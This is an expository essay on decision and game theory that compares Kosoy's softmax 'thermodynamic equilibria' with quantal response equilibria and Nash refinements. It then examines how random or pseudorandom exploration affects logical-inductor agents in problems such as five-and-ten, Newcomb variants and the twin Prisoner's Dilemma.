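In Osborne's Prisoner's Dilemma, a player's payoff is 1 lower from cooperating than from defecting, whatever the other player does. A softmax player therefore cooperates with probability 1/(1 + exp(1/T)), which is 0.27 at T = 1 and 0.00005 at T = 0.1. The other player's probability of cooperating does not appear in the formula, so two softmax twins cooperate no more often than two strangers.

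Kosoy gives a second description of the same agent. The entropy of a mixture μ is

S(μ) = −Σ μ(a) ln μ(a),

which is zero for a pure act and largest when all options are equally likely. A softmax agent chooses the mixture that maximises its expected utility plus T times this entropy. At the maximum, the agent can't gain by moving a little probability from one option to another, so U(a) − T ln μ(a) must be the same for every option. Solving for μ(a) gives the softmax rule. In the Prisoner's Dilemma at T = 1, the agent sacrifices 0.27 of expected utility for 0.58 of entropy.

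The usual case against randomising depends on the agent's objective being linear in its choice probabilities, and the entropy term makes it curved. An agent with this objective strictly prefers one particular mixture, whereas Harper's man in Damascus is indifferent between tossing the coin and leaving. *Trembling hand perfection for mixed quantal/best response equilibria* uses a similar device to treat noisy players as exact maximisers of an altered objective. But if the other players' behaviour is fixed, a softmax agent still has a lower expected payoff than a maximiser whenever its options differ in value.

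Economists knew this equilibrium long before Kosoy named it. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) introduced it as a statistical model of how people play, and it is usually called the logit quantal response equilibrium. The paper's precision parameter λ is 1/T. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) traces the idea to psychologists who asked people to compare two lights or two sounds and found that mistakes were more common when the difference was small. Unlike an early rule that made each option's probability proportional to its payoff, the exponential form works with negative payoffs, and its predictions do not change when a constant is added to every payoff.

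The noise may represent mistakes, or features of the payoffs that an observer can't see. Kosoy's agent would instead apply the rule deliberately, using pseudorandom "logical coin flips" to pick an option. She expected one could adapt the CDT agents with reflective oracles to play thermodynamic equilibria, but did not work out how.

### Equilibrium at a fixed temperature and at zero

In a thermodynamic equilibrium, every player's probabilities are the softmax response to everyone else's. Kosoy allows each player its own temperature. At least one equilibrium always exists, and we can prove this with Brouwer's fixed-point theorem instead of Kakutani's because the softmax response is a single mixture that varies continuously with the other players' probabilities.

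The version of Matching Pennies in which the matcher earns 1 for matching on heads and 1/2 for matching on tails shows what happens as T falls:

| T | Matcher shows heads | Mismatcher shows heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.474 |
| 0.1 | 0.533 | 0.342 |
| Limit as T goes to 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The players keep randomising however low the temperature T is. For the mismatcher to show heads a third of the time, its payoff from tails must exceed its payoff from heads by 0.69T. This advantage shrinks in proportion to T, so the odds settle at two to one. The limiting odds depend on how fast the difference in payoff shrinks as T goes to zero. If the difference stays fixed, the probability of the worse option goes to zero. If it shrinks in proportion to T, both options keep a positive probability, at unequal odds. If it shrinks faster than T, they become equally likely.

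Kosoy calls a set of strategies a thermodynamic equilibrium at zero temperature if it is the limit of a sequence of thermodynamic equilibria whose temperatures all go to zero. One always exists, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and so any sequence of strategy sets has a convergent subsequence. Every such limit is a Nash equilibrium, because if one option were worse than another by a fixed amount d in the limit, the ratio of its probability to the better option's would be about exp(−d/T), which goes to zero as T does.

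Some Nash equilibria are not limits of softmax play as the noise vanishes. Suppose two players earn 1 each if both choose A, and nothing otherwise. Both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, since neither gains by switching alone. But A is never worse than B, so a softmax player always chooses A with probability at least 1/2. The other player's expected payoff is therefore at least 1/2 higher from A than from B, so both players choose A with certainty in the limit.

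McKelvey and Palfrey also showed how to select a single limit in generic games, meaning those without special coincidences among the payoffs. One starts with the equilibrium at infinite temperature, where everyone chooses uniformly at random, and follows it as the temperature falls. Velez and Brown (2018), in *Empirical equilibrium*, warn against confusing this limit with the set of all limits. Kosoy's definition includes the whole set.

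### Trembles and refinements

Game theorists have several stricter versions of Nash equilibrium, most of which require the equilibrium to survive occasional mistakes. *Player-Compatible Learning and Player-Compatible Equilibrium* (2017) compactly defines two of them, starting from strategies that give every option positive probability.

- If every option that is not a best reply has probability below ε, the strategies form an ε-perfect equilibrium. A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is a limit of these as ε goes to zero.
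- If, of any two options with different expected utilities, the worse has less than ε times the probability of the better, the strategies form an ε-proper equilibrium. A proper equilibrium is a limit of these as ε goes to zero.

Subgame-perfect equilibrium instead requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that the players never reach. A subgame starts at a decision point that the player can tell apart from every other, and it contains everything that may follow. If a player can't tell several situations apart, the subgame must contain all of them or none. The requirement rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out.

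Kosoy thought trembling-hand perfection too weak for her purpose, because one may choose the trembles freely and so prop up a bad equilibrium. A game that Velez and Brown adapt from Roger Myerson shows how:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | −9, −9 |
| B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −7, −7 |
| C | −9, −9 | −7, −7 | −7, −7 |

Both players choosing B is a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium. A's expected payoff exceeds B's by the probability that the other player chooses A minus twice the probability that it chooses C, so B is the better reply if slips to C are at least as common as slips to A. But a slip to C lowers a player's payoff by 7, while a slip to A lowers it by almost nothing. Proper equilibrium accounts for this difference and leaves only the outcome in which both choose A.

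Softmax also rules out the equilibrium in which both players choose B. Near that equilibrium at T = 0.1, a player would choose C with probability of about exp(−70), or 4 × 10⁻³¹. A could then be worse than B by only a minute fraction of T, so softmax would give A about as much probability as B, which contradicts the assumption that both players choose B nearly all the time. Different temperatures would not restore the equilibrium, because each player would need a much lower temperature than the other, which is impossible.

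Kosoy also stated that the zero-temperature limit is always trembling-hand perfect, and said she believed it is subgame perfect in finite games played in stages. In the comments, Paul Christiano asked whether her equilibria differ meaningfully from proper equilibria. Kosoy replied that at zero temperature they plausibly don't. She said that softmax at positive temperatures restricts the probabilities more tightly than the definition of an ε-proper equilibrium does, but she was not sure this mattered. She later added that her version might have an advantage in games with infinitely many options.

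Both claims fail in games small enough to solve by hand. The numbers below come from solving the softmax equations directly, and neither they nor the games are taken from Kosoy or from McKelvey and Palfrey.

### A dominated act that keeps half the weight

The first game has a row player, who chooses U or D, and a column player, who chooses L or R. The row player's payoff comes first:

| | L | R |
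|---|---|---|
| U | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| D | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

U weakly dominates D, meaning D is never better than U and is sometimes worse. If the column player might choose R, U is the row player's only best reply. The row player therefore chooses U with certainty in every trembling-hand perfect equilibrium.

The column player earns 1 more from L than from R, so at temperature T it plays R with probability r = 1/(1 + exp(1/T)). U is then better than D by r, so the row player chooses U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−r/T)).

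| T | Column plays R | Row plays U |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.567 |
| 0.2 | 0.0067 | 0.508 |
| 0.1 | 0.000045 | 0.5001 |

Lowering the temperature T for both players makes the row player less decisive. The row player's noise falls in proportion to T, but the advantage of U over D depends on the column player's mistakes, which become exponentially rare. At T = 0.1, that advantage is only about 1/2,200 of the temperature. As T approaches zero, the probability that the row player chooses D approaches one half.

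This limit is consistent with McKelvey and Palfrey's theorem, which guarantees only that limits are Nash equilibria. If the column player always plays L, then U and D both earn 1, so the row player can't gain by changing its odds. The equations have only one solution at each common temperature, so following the solution down from high temperatures leads to the same limit.

The example also answers Christiano's question. In the only proper equilibrium, the row player certainly chooses U, and softmax players with a common temperature T never approach it. Proper equilibrium makes the worse of two options vanishingly rare however small the difference in payoff, but under softmax the two are chosen almost equally often when that difference is small compared with T.

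The row player can choose U more reliably if its temperature is much lower than the column player's. If the column player stays at T = 0.1, the row player needs a temperature of about 0.00002 to choose U 90% of the time. Depending on how quickly each temperature falls, the limiting probability of U can be any number from 1/2 to 1. Kosoy's definition allows all these limits, since it requires only that both temperatures go to zero. For zero-sum games, *Thermal Min-Max Games* (Ichikawa, 2026) takes the follower's temperature to zero first and then the leader's, which recovers the ordinary Nash value.

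Velez and Brown find the same range, from 1/2 to 1, in a very similar game with a much broader model of noise, which assumes only that a player who chooses one option more often than another expects a higher payoff from it. Their results suggest that D's survival does not depend on the exponential formula, though the exact figure of one half depends on both the formula and how one counts the options. If D came in two versions with identical payoffs, the row player would choose each a third of the time, and so make the dominated choice two-thirds of the time.

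The same indifference arises in a three-player game in which each player picks one of two sides and wants to be in the minority. If two players settle on opposite sides, the third joins a majority whichever side it picks. *Congestion, equilibrium and learning* (2007) shows that the game has a softmax limit in which this third player picks each side with probability exactly 1/2.

Keeping some weight on a weakly dominated act may be a strength in a description of how people choose. Velez and Brown cite many experiments in which people persistently choose such acts, along with field data from high-stakes school and career choices. But Kosoy wanted a standard for ideal agents, and an ideal agent has no reason to risk D when choosing U loses nothing.

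### A threat that nobody tests

In the second game, an entrant decides whether to enter a market. If it enters, the incumbent decides whether to accommodate it or fight.

| Outcome | Entrant | Incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | 2 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent accommodates | 1 | 1 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent fights | −3 | −1 |

Once the entrant is in, fighting lowers the incumbent's payoff by 2, so in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium the entrant enters and the incumbent accommodates. There are also Nash equilibria in which the entrant stays out and the incumbent would fight at least a quarter of the time if it entered. Being willing to fight doesn't lower the incumbent's payoff in these equilibria, because it never has to. Hou (2026), in *Selecting Normal-Form Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, gives such non-credible threats as a standard reason for wanting stricter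 versions of Nash equilibrium.

Suppose both players apply softmax to whole policies, so that the incumbent chooses beforehand between "fight if the entrant enters" and "accommodate if the entrant enters". Let e be the probability of entry and f the probability that the incumbent picks the policy of fighting. Entering is worth 1 − 4f, and accommodating is better than fighting by 2e. The equilibrium conditions are

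e = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1 − 4f)/T)) and f = 1 / (1 + exp(2e/T)).

At low temperatures, one solution has the entrant staying out:

| T | Probability of entry | Probability of being disposed to fight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.012 | 0.469 |
| 0.15 | 0.0014 | 0.495 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.4998 |

In the limit, the entrant always stays out, and the incumbent would fight half the time if the entrant came in. This is not subgame perfect. It isn't trembling-hand perfect either, since fighting is weakly dominated. The 50% risk of a fight keeps the entrant out, so the incumbent earns 2 instead of 1.

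The equations have other solutions at low temperatures, including one that approaches the subgame-perfect equilibrium. Above a temperature of about 0.21 there is only one solution, and following it as the temperature falls to zero leads to entry and accommodation. McKelvey and Palfrey's method of selecting a limit therefore gives the subgame-perfect equilibrium here, although Kosoy's definition also accepts the other limit.

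That success depends on the payoffs. If the entrant loses 9 in a fight instead of 3, entry has a very poor expected payoff against the uniform behaviour at high temperatures. At T = 1, the entrant already enters only 2% of the time, and the incumbent is disposed to fight 49% of the time. If we follow this equilibrium to zero temperature, the entrant stays out and the incumbent remains undecided.

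Hou's work on computing these equilibria helps explain the failure. The number of complete policies grows exponentially with the number of situations a player may face, so listing them all soon becomes impractical. Hou instead uses a formula that adds up payoffs and entropy one decision point at a time. When the other players' choices rarely lead to a decision point, the formula reduces the payoff at stake there but not the entropy. The incumbent therefore gets the full benefit of staying random about a fight that will almost never happen, and loses almost no expected payoff by doing so.

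### Noise at each decision

The incumbent behaves very differently if it applies softmax only after the entrant has entered. It then compares payoffs of 1 and −1 and fights with probability 1/(1 + exp(2/T)), whatever the chance of entry was.

| T | Probability of entry | Probability of fighting after entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.00005 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.000000002 |

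McKelvey and Palfrey (1998) introduced this version in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* and called it the agent quantal response equilibrium. It treats a player who faces several decisions as several agents with the same payoffs, one for each decision point. Each agent compares what its own options are worth from that point on and randomises separately.

The agent form also rules out some empty threats outside subgames. In a three-player example that Hou takes from Reinhard Selten, player 1 can go right and earn 3, or go left and let player 2 move. In one family of Nash equilibria, player 1 goes right because player 2, if it got to move, would take its worse option at least a third of the time. If player 2 always took its better option, player 1 could earn 4 by going left. Subgame perfection doesn't rule out this threat, because player 3 can't tell the two routes apart,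 so player 2's decision doesn't begin a subgame. Softmax over whole policies, with a common temperature, allows a limit in which player 2 would take the worse option half the time, which is enough to make player 1 go right.

Sequential equilibrium deals with such cases by requiring each player to have a belief about where it is in the game whenever it can't tell, and to act optimally at every decision, even one that the players never reach. *Computing sequential equilibria using agent quantal response equilibria* (2010) states that every limit of agent quantal response equilibria, as the noise vanishes, is a sequential equilibrium. Kosoy's belief about subgame perfection is therefore correct if one applies softmax at each decision point instead of to whole policies.

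Her claim about trembling-hand perfection still fails when the noise is moved. In the game with U and D, each player makes only one decision, so the two kinds of softmax are identical and the row player still chooses D half the time. Sequential equilibrium also allows that outcome. The textbook *Game Theory* (2015) points out that sequential equilibrium does not always eliminate weakly dominated choices, which is one reason game theorists also use trembling-hand perfection.

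Even trembling-hand perfection depends on whether players make mistakes in their plans or in their individual actions. Blume and Meier note in *Perfect quasi-perfect equilibrium* (2019) that an equilibrium can survive small mistakes at each decision and still involve a weakly dominated plan.

Noise at each decision also makes the result depend on how one draws the game tree. Suppose D again comes in two identical versions. If the row player chooses among U and the two versions in one step, D gets two-thirds of the weight in the limit. If it first chooses between U and D and then picks a version, D gets half. Many theorists hold that such inessential changes should make no difference. McKelvey and Palfrey acknowledge that their agent form violates this principle, but they report that its predictions match some experiments in which people played differently when only the form of the game changed.

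Small errors at later decisions can also change what is best at earlier ones. Goeree and colleagues describe the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a growing pot or pass. In one version, player A can take $4 and leave $1 for player B. If A passes, B can take $8 and leave $2 for A, and so on. Reasoning backwards from the last turn, A should take at once, but in experiments people did so less than 10% of the time. A player who expects the other to pass fairly often, even by mistake, may do better by passing too. McKelvey and Palfrey found that their agent form could account for behaviour in this game that researchers had attributed to altruism.

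When the noise is over whole policies, a low temperature doesn't make an agent predictable in every situation. Suppose a situation arises with probability π, and one action there is better than another by d. At temperature T, the odds in favour of policies that choose the better action are exp(πd/T) to 1. If d is 1, an agent with a temperature of 0.001 makes a routine choice almost perfectly, but its odds of choosing the better action are nearly even in a situation that arises one time in a million. It would need a temperature of about 0.0000002 to get that choice right 99% of the time.

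A UDT agent that chose its policies by softmax would have the same weakness, except where other agents respond to what it would do. In Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, for example, the million depends on the agent's policy, so a large payoff is at stake. If the agent applied softmax only after observing its situation, it would lose this advantage, and a responder in the Ultimatum Game would go back to accepting almost every unfair offer.

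## Exploration noise and the question of what would happen otherwise

A softmax agent gives every option some probability, however bad. This hurts the agent's performance somewhat, but it can also help, because an agent that never performs an act may be unable to work out what the act is worth. Several decision theorists have therefore proposed that agents occasionally act at random. This works well unless somebody is predicting the agent, in which case the results of the random acts can mislead it.

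### The five-and-ten problem

An EDT agent values an act a by its average utility in the cases where it performs a. If 1[a] stands for a quantity that is 1 in those cases and 0 in all others, the value is

E(U | A = a) = E(U × 1[a]) / P(A = a).

If the agent is certain that it won't perform a, the conditional probability of any outcome given a is zero divided by zero. In *Coherent Care*, Demski considers requiring an agent's beliefs to match what happens, including its own actions. An agent that met this requirement would give probability zero to every act it was not going to choose, so EDT could not compare those acts with the chosen one. Demski thinks there are several possible repairs but does not commit to any.

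Agents that reason by proof have a similar problem. Suppose a $5 bill and a $10 bill lie on a table, and the agent may take one. It looks for proofs of statements such as "if I take the $5, I get $5" and performs the act with the highest proven payoff. In logic, an "if" statement with a false premise is true whatever its conclusion. An agent that proved "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing" would take the $5. The first half of the statement would then be true because the agent gets $5, and the second half would be true because the agent doesn't take the $10.

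The statement would therefore be true if the agent could prove it. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove this conditional can also prove the statement itself. An agent that looks for this proof first will find it and not take the $10.

One remedy is the chicken rule, also called playing chicken with the universe. If an agent finds a proof that it won't perform some act, it immediately performs that act. As long as the proof system is consistent, the agent never finds such a proof and never has to apply the rule. But the rule prevents the agent from dismissing an act by proving that it won't perform it.

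### Trying each act occasionally

Often an agent can't prove what its actions will lead to, so it has to generalise from experience. A logical inductor models this kind of reasoning. It assigns probabilities to mathematical claims, including claims about what a program will output, and improves them with more computation. It works like a betting market in which simple programs, called traders, buy and sell claims. The prices serve as probabilities and adjust so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

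Garrabrant shows in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* that the five-and-ten problem still arises in this setting. In each round, an agent consults the market and takes whichever bill, $5 or $10, has the higher expected payoff conditional on taking it. Suppose one trader holds most of the market's wealth and bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the $5, and nothing if it takes the $10. The agent believes these prices and takes the $5. The first bet was accurate, and the market cancels the second because the agent didn't take the $10. The trader therefore loses no money and can make the same bets in the next round.

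A commenter pointed out that this example is easy to fix, because a market that gives probability 1 to whatever the agent has already proved will price the $10 correctly. The difficulty remains when no proof is available. Another commenter suggested making the market treat each act as having at least a small probability. But the market would still cancel the trader's bet whenever the agent took the $5, so the trader would lose nothing unless the agent sometimes actually took the $10.

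This is the purpose of epsilon-exploration, in which the agent performs each act at random with a small probability ε. The trader now loses money whenever exploration makes the agent take the $10, and the agent learns to take it in all but about a fraction ε of the rounds. Garrabrant's agent explores pseudorandomly, using a computation that the market cannot predict. If the market could predict when the agent would explore, it could again predict the agent's act with certainty.

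Rare acts are also harder to evaluate than common ones. *Musings on Exploration* points out that dividing by a small probability magnifies any error in the estimate. If the estimate of E(U × 1[a]) is off by 0.001, the estimated value of a is off by 0.1 when the agent performs a with probability 1%, and by 1 when the probability is 0.1%.

### Copies that explore separately

Suppose two copies of an agent play Osborne's Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, and each looks only at the payoff of the current round. Exploration makes each copy switch to its less usual act with probability ε, and each uses a private coin. A copy then observes the following average payoffs:

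| What the copies usually do | Payoff when it cooperates | Payoff when it defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 − 2ε | 3 − 2ε |
| Defect | 2ε | 1 + 2ε |

If the copies start by cooperating, each sees that its rare defections usually meet cooperation and yield nearly 3, while its cooperation yields nearly 2, so both switch to defection. After that, their rare acts of cooperation usually meet defection and yield almost nothing, so neither has a reason to switch back. Making ε smaller does not help, because defection always looks better by exactly 1.

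The result is different if the copies share the coin. When one explores by defecting, the other does too, so each earns 1 instead of the 2 they earn by cooperating. Copies that start by cooperating therefore keep cooperating, and copies that start by defecting learn to cooperate. Exact copies share the coin only if they compute the same pseudorandom numbers in the same rounds.

The agent's uncertainty about its own reasoning also matters. Suppose a copy with a private coin expects to cooperate but thinks there is a probability q that its reasoning will lead to defection, in which case the other copy's reasoning will too. If q and ε are both small, its expected payoff given that it defects is about

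(q × 1 + ε × 3) / (q + ε).

This is below 2, the payoff from cooperating, only if q is greater than ε. An agent that explores more rarely than it expects to change its mind can therefore keep cooperating. But a learner becomes more certain of its conclusions over time, so q falls, and once q is below ε, defecting looks better.

Garrabrant calls this obstacle "untaken actions are not observable". An agent can perform an act because it seems best or because it is exploring, and other agents may be able to predict only the first. He gives a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has the same beliefs as the agent. For example, suppose the agent takes either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and also gets $100 times the market's probability that it will take the $5. That probability can't reflect when the agent will explore, so taking the $10 earns $5 more in every round, and the agent learns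 to take it almost always. If exploration changes its act 1% of the time, it averages $10.95, whereas an agent that usually took the $5 would average $104.05.

An agent would learn the better policy if the predictor could foresee its exploration. In the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, such a predictor would fill the opaque box whenever the agent was about to explore by taking only that box. The agent would see that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000, so it would learn to take one box.

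In 2010, Gary Drescher proposed a harder problem, known as Agent Simulates Predictor, in which the predictor has less computing power than the agent. The agent can work out what the predictor has concluded, so it treats the contents of the opaque box as settled and takes both boxes. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can foresee this by simpler reasoning, so it leaves the box empty. Exploration doesn't help, because the predictor doesn't know when the agent will explore. When the agent takes one box at random, it finds nothing and concludes that two-boxing is better.

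### Keeping a secret from the predictor

Garrabrant's other obstacle remains even when the predictor can foresee exploration. The agent knows a bit b that the predictor does not, and b is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent again chooses between $5 and $10. If b is 1, it also receives a large reward if the predictor expects that the agent would have taken the $5 had b been 0.

Suppose the reward is $100. The best policy is to take the $5 when b is 0 and the $10 when b is 1, which averages $57.50. But an agent that already knows b will take the $10 either way, because the reward is unavailable if b is 0, and if b is 1 the agent can't change what it would have done had b been 0. It therefore averages $10.

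Garrabrant compares this to people who behave the same way whether or not they know a secret, even when this is worse for them, so that their behaviour reveals nothing when they do know one. An agent that had not yet learned b would want to commit to the better policy, or to change its decision theory.

A UDT agent would choose the better policy by using the beliefs it held before it learned b. But b may be the result of a computation, and a logical inductor has no suitable earlier state to return to. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) explain in *Understanding Trust* that the inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it has not yet had time to make them coherent.

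### Exploring less and less often

An agent can reduce its losses from exploring by exploring less often over time. The frequency must fall to zero, but slowly enough that no misleading trader can survive.

If the agent explores in round n with probability 2⁻ⁿ, it expects to explore only once in total. A rich enough trader can afford that loss and keep a good act looking bad forever. If the probability is 1/n instead, exploration still becomes rarer, but the expected total grows without limit, reaching about 14 in the first million rounds. A trader that bets against a good act every time will then eventually run out of money.

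A trader can get around the 1/n schedule by betting only in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. On average, the agent explores only once across all of those rounds. *What Would I Do* uses a similar construction to show that the agent must explore infinitely often in every simple subset of the rounds.

Garrabrant's solution gives a positive weight p(X) to every subset X of rounds that a program can quickly compute, with the weights adding up to 1. The agent explores with probability at least p(X)/k in the kth round of X. This guarantees unlimited exploration in every such subset, while the overall frequency of exploration falls to zero.

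The guarantee may take a very long time to matter. If the powers of two have a weight of 0.001 and the other subsets add little exploration in those rounds, the agent will pass more than 10⁴⁰⁰ powers of two before it expects to have explored in one of them. This schedule also doesn't help the two copies, because when one defects to explore, the other still cooperates, however rare such defections are.

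Unlimited exploration is disastrous if an act can do permanent harm. *Musings on Exploration* gives the examples of launching a nuclear arsenal and flying downwards close to the ground. An agent that takes a fatal act with probability 1% at each decision has a 37% chance of surviving 100 decisions. If the probability is 1/n at the nth decision, starting with the second, the chance of surviving N decisions is 1/N, so the agent eventually dies. If the probability is 2⁻ⁿ, starting with the first decision, the agent has about a 29% chance of surviving forever, but it may also keep a false belief. If the draws are independent, any schedule that guarantees unlimited evidence about a fatal act also guarantees that the agent will perform it.

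One commenter on the post replied that the agent could learn mostly from simulations of similar but simpler agents, so that any particular agent would run only a small risk. The post's author answered that this might make exploration more informative but would not make the agent explore less.

The post recommends exploring only when the agent expects the information to be worth the risk. The usual model of logical inductor agents can't represent this trade-off, because it scores each round separately. The author also expects capable agents to remove random exploration from their own programs. Demski disagreed, arguing that an agent would keep random exploration if it recognised that it could not otherwise evaluate its alternatives.

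An environment can also penalise exploration directly. In the Troll Bridge problem, staying put is worth 0.5 and crossing a bridge is worth 1, but if the agent crosses to explore, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. An agent that normally stays put crosses only when exploring, so it learns that crossing is worth 0. An agent that normally crosses succeeds almost every time, so it keeps crossing. *Musings on Exploration* calls the problem unfair, because a troll could target almost any learning method this way, and random trials are one of the main ways to find out what causes what.

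### Exploration that others can foresee

In *Predictable Exploration*, Demski considers letting other agents foresee an agent's exploration. The agent could then learn what happens when others expect it to take a particular action, and in Newcomb's problem it would learn to take one box.

But if the agent can foresee its own exploration, it again has to evaluate acts that it knows it won't perform. Other agents may also exploit predictable exploration. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an opponent who knows that the agent is about to cooperate can defect, so the agent will probably learn to defect as well. Demski adds that an agent can't learn from predictable acts which mixture to use in games where it ought to randomise.

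He therefore suggests exploring over policies. One such policy is NicerBot, which estimates the other player's probability of cooperating, x, and cooperates with probability x + ε, up to a maximum of 1, where ε is small. With Osborne's payoffs, the other player's average payoff is 1 + x + 2ε until NicerBot reaches this maximum, so an opponent who knows the policy does best to cooperate with probability 1 − ε. If two NicerBots play each other, each raises its probability of cooperating above the other's until both cooperate with certainty.

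An agent that occasionally and predictably used NicerBot could discover that the policy works well, and adopt it. But Demski notes that the usual logical inductor agents would defect against NicerBot, whether they follow CDT or EDT. A more sophisticated opponent might also defect, to teach the agent an even more generous policy.

Demski proposes choosing the policy with an earlier state of the market, so that the agent can't foresee its own exploration. The early market can't predict when the agent will explore, but other agents that compute for longer can. The later, better-informed market then supplies the beliefs that the policy takes as input. For example, the early market might choose NicerBot, and the later market would estimate the other player's probability of cooperating.

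The early market must have learned enough to choose a sensible policy, but if the agent waits too long, others can no longer predict its choice. Demski thinks a logical inductor probably has a suitable window in Agent Simulates Predictor, because even an early market can learn to rely on the predictor. An agent that relies on proofs probably has no such window, because by the time it can prove that the predictor is reliable, the predictor probably can no longer predict its choice.

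A commenter described these methods in terms of links between an agent and whatever predicts it. Ordinary exploration breaks these links, which helps against Death but is harmful with a partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The commenter wanted agents to choose policies that keep the useful links and break the harmful ones, but acknowledged that they would still need a way to evaluate policies they do not choose.

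### Pseudorandom choice

Kosoy makes all of the agent's choices pseudorandom, without a separate exploration step. Her earlier method for estimating the results of acts the agent doesn't take works only if the agent can't predict itself too well, and pseudorandom choice ensures that it can't.

For example, suppose an agent wants to perform three acts with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It computes a pseudorandom number between 0 and 1 and performs the first act if the number is at most 0.5. Otherwise it computes another, and performs the second act if that number is at most 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If not, it performs the third.

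Kosoy's theorem limits how certain an efficient predictor can be that the agent won't perform an act. Suppose there are n acts, and the agent gives each a probability of at least ζ. If the agent computes these probabilities without further randomness, the predictor's probability for the act it considers least likely is, on average and apart from a small error, at least

ζⁿ / (n(n + 1)).

With two acts and ζ = 0.01, this guarantees only about 1 in 60,000, although the agent performs each act at least 1% of the time. With ten acts, the guarantee is about 10⁻²². Any guarantee above zero makes the conditional estimates well defined, but they may still be very inaccurate, because dividing by such a small number magnifies any error. A smaller ζ also requires a more precise pseudorandom source. Kosoy proves that a randomly chosen function will almost certainly serve as a source, but the proof does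 not provide one that is easy to compute.

Paul Christiano commented that Kosoy's approach was essentially the same as playing chicken with the universe, which corresponds to choosing at a very low temperature. Both methods prevent the agent from ruling out an act in advance, but a consistent agent never has to apply the chicken rule, while an agent at a low temperature will occasionally perform its unlikely acts. Kosoy replied that her construction more or less formalised Christiano's ideas. She planned to have the agent choose among policies, because a pseudorandom choice among acts would still make it behave like a CDT agent.

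### Testing promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid asking what an unchosen option would have earned. Their agent faces a sequence of decisions. In each one, it chooses an option, estimates that option's reward, and then observes only that reward.

The agent also considers a set of hypotheses, such as all those that a program can compute within a certain time. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent counts as rational if it meets two conditions:

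- In the long run, its estimates do not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by following its recommendation. The total of the rewards minus the promises on these tests must fall without limit.

The agent may therefore reject an attractive promise only if it keeps finding that the promise is false. Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two options. The first always pays 1/2, and the second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent that knew everything about its own program could not choose the better option, because the second would pay 1 if it chose the first and 0 if it chose the second.

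The agent learns to choose the first option. A hypothesis that recommends this option and promises 1/2 is always right, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 1/2. Since its estimates may not exceed its rewards on average, the agent must also earn at least 1/2 on average. It can do this only by choosing the first option almost every time. A hypothesis that recommends the second option and promises 0.9 earns nothing when tested, so its total falls by 0.9 with each test.

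The theory treats pseudorandom options the same way as random ones. If an agent can bet on remote binary digits of π and can't predict them better than chance, it learns to value each bet at 1/2.

When two such agents play a game repeatedly, they can settle on any pattern of play, including a correlated one, that gives each at least what it could guarantee for itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they may learn to cooperate or to defect. If they almost always cooperate, each earns about 2 and can't keep estimating more than that. Each must then keep testing hypotheses that recommend defection and predict slightly more than 2. These hypotheses fail only if the other agent also defects in at least about half of the tests. If the agents used private coins to decide when to test, the other agent would almost always cooperate during a test, and defecting would yield 3. The agents can therefore continue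 to cooperate only if their tests often coincide, which the theory allows but does not require.

### Near copies

Exploration can create a difference between two agents that otherwise run the same program. SMK (2022) argues in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* that any other small difference between FDT agents' programs may also be enough to make them defect.

Real agents can only approximate an ideal decision theory, using shortcuts and random sampling, and two agents will probably do so in different ways. SMK suggests thinking of an approximation as the ideal theory's choice with some noise added. Suppose an agent asks what would happen if its own algorithm gave a different output, and treats this as a causal question about mathematics. On this view, changing the output of its own approximation doesn't affect the other agent's. Defection then gives a better outcome whatever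 the other agent does, so both agents defect.

The agent could still cooperate if it thought the probability r that the two algorithms are identical was above 1/2, since cooperating earns 1 more than defecting if they are identical and 1 less if they are independent. SMK thinks r would be far smaller, because there are so many possible approximations and even a slight difference means the algorithms aren't identical.

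The result changes if the agent conditions on its choice, as an EDT agent does. If it thinks the other agent will match its choice with probability m, whichever act it chooses, then cooperating is worth 2m and defecting is worth 3 − 2m, so it cooperates if m is above 3/4. Suppose the ideal theory is equally likely to recommend either act, and each agent follows it with probability c, with independent errors. Then m = c² + (1 − c)², so the agents cooperate if c is above about 0.85, which allows each of them to make mistakes almost 15% of the time.

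SMK considers several ways to save the causal version. The agents might follow the ideal theory exactly in simple problems and approximate it only in harder ones. But they would need to draw the line in exactly the same place, since SMK identifies each algorithm with its complete table of choices. Alternatively, each agent could imagine that it is carrying out the ideal theory and that the other agent's choice follows from it. SMK argues that each agent would then secretly defect while expecting the other to cooperate.

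Charlie Steiner replied that this takes the rules about mathematical causes too seriously. In his view, an agent adds these rules to its model of the world because they help it make decisions, so it may group similar algorithms together. This would restore cooperation, but FDT would then need a rule to decide when two algorithms are similar enough to group.

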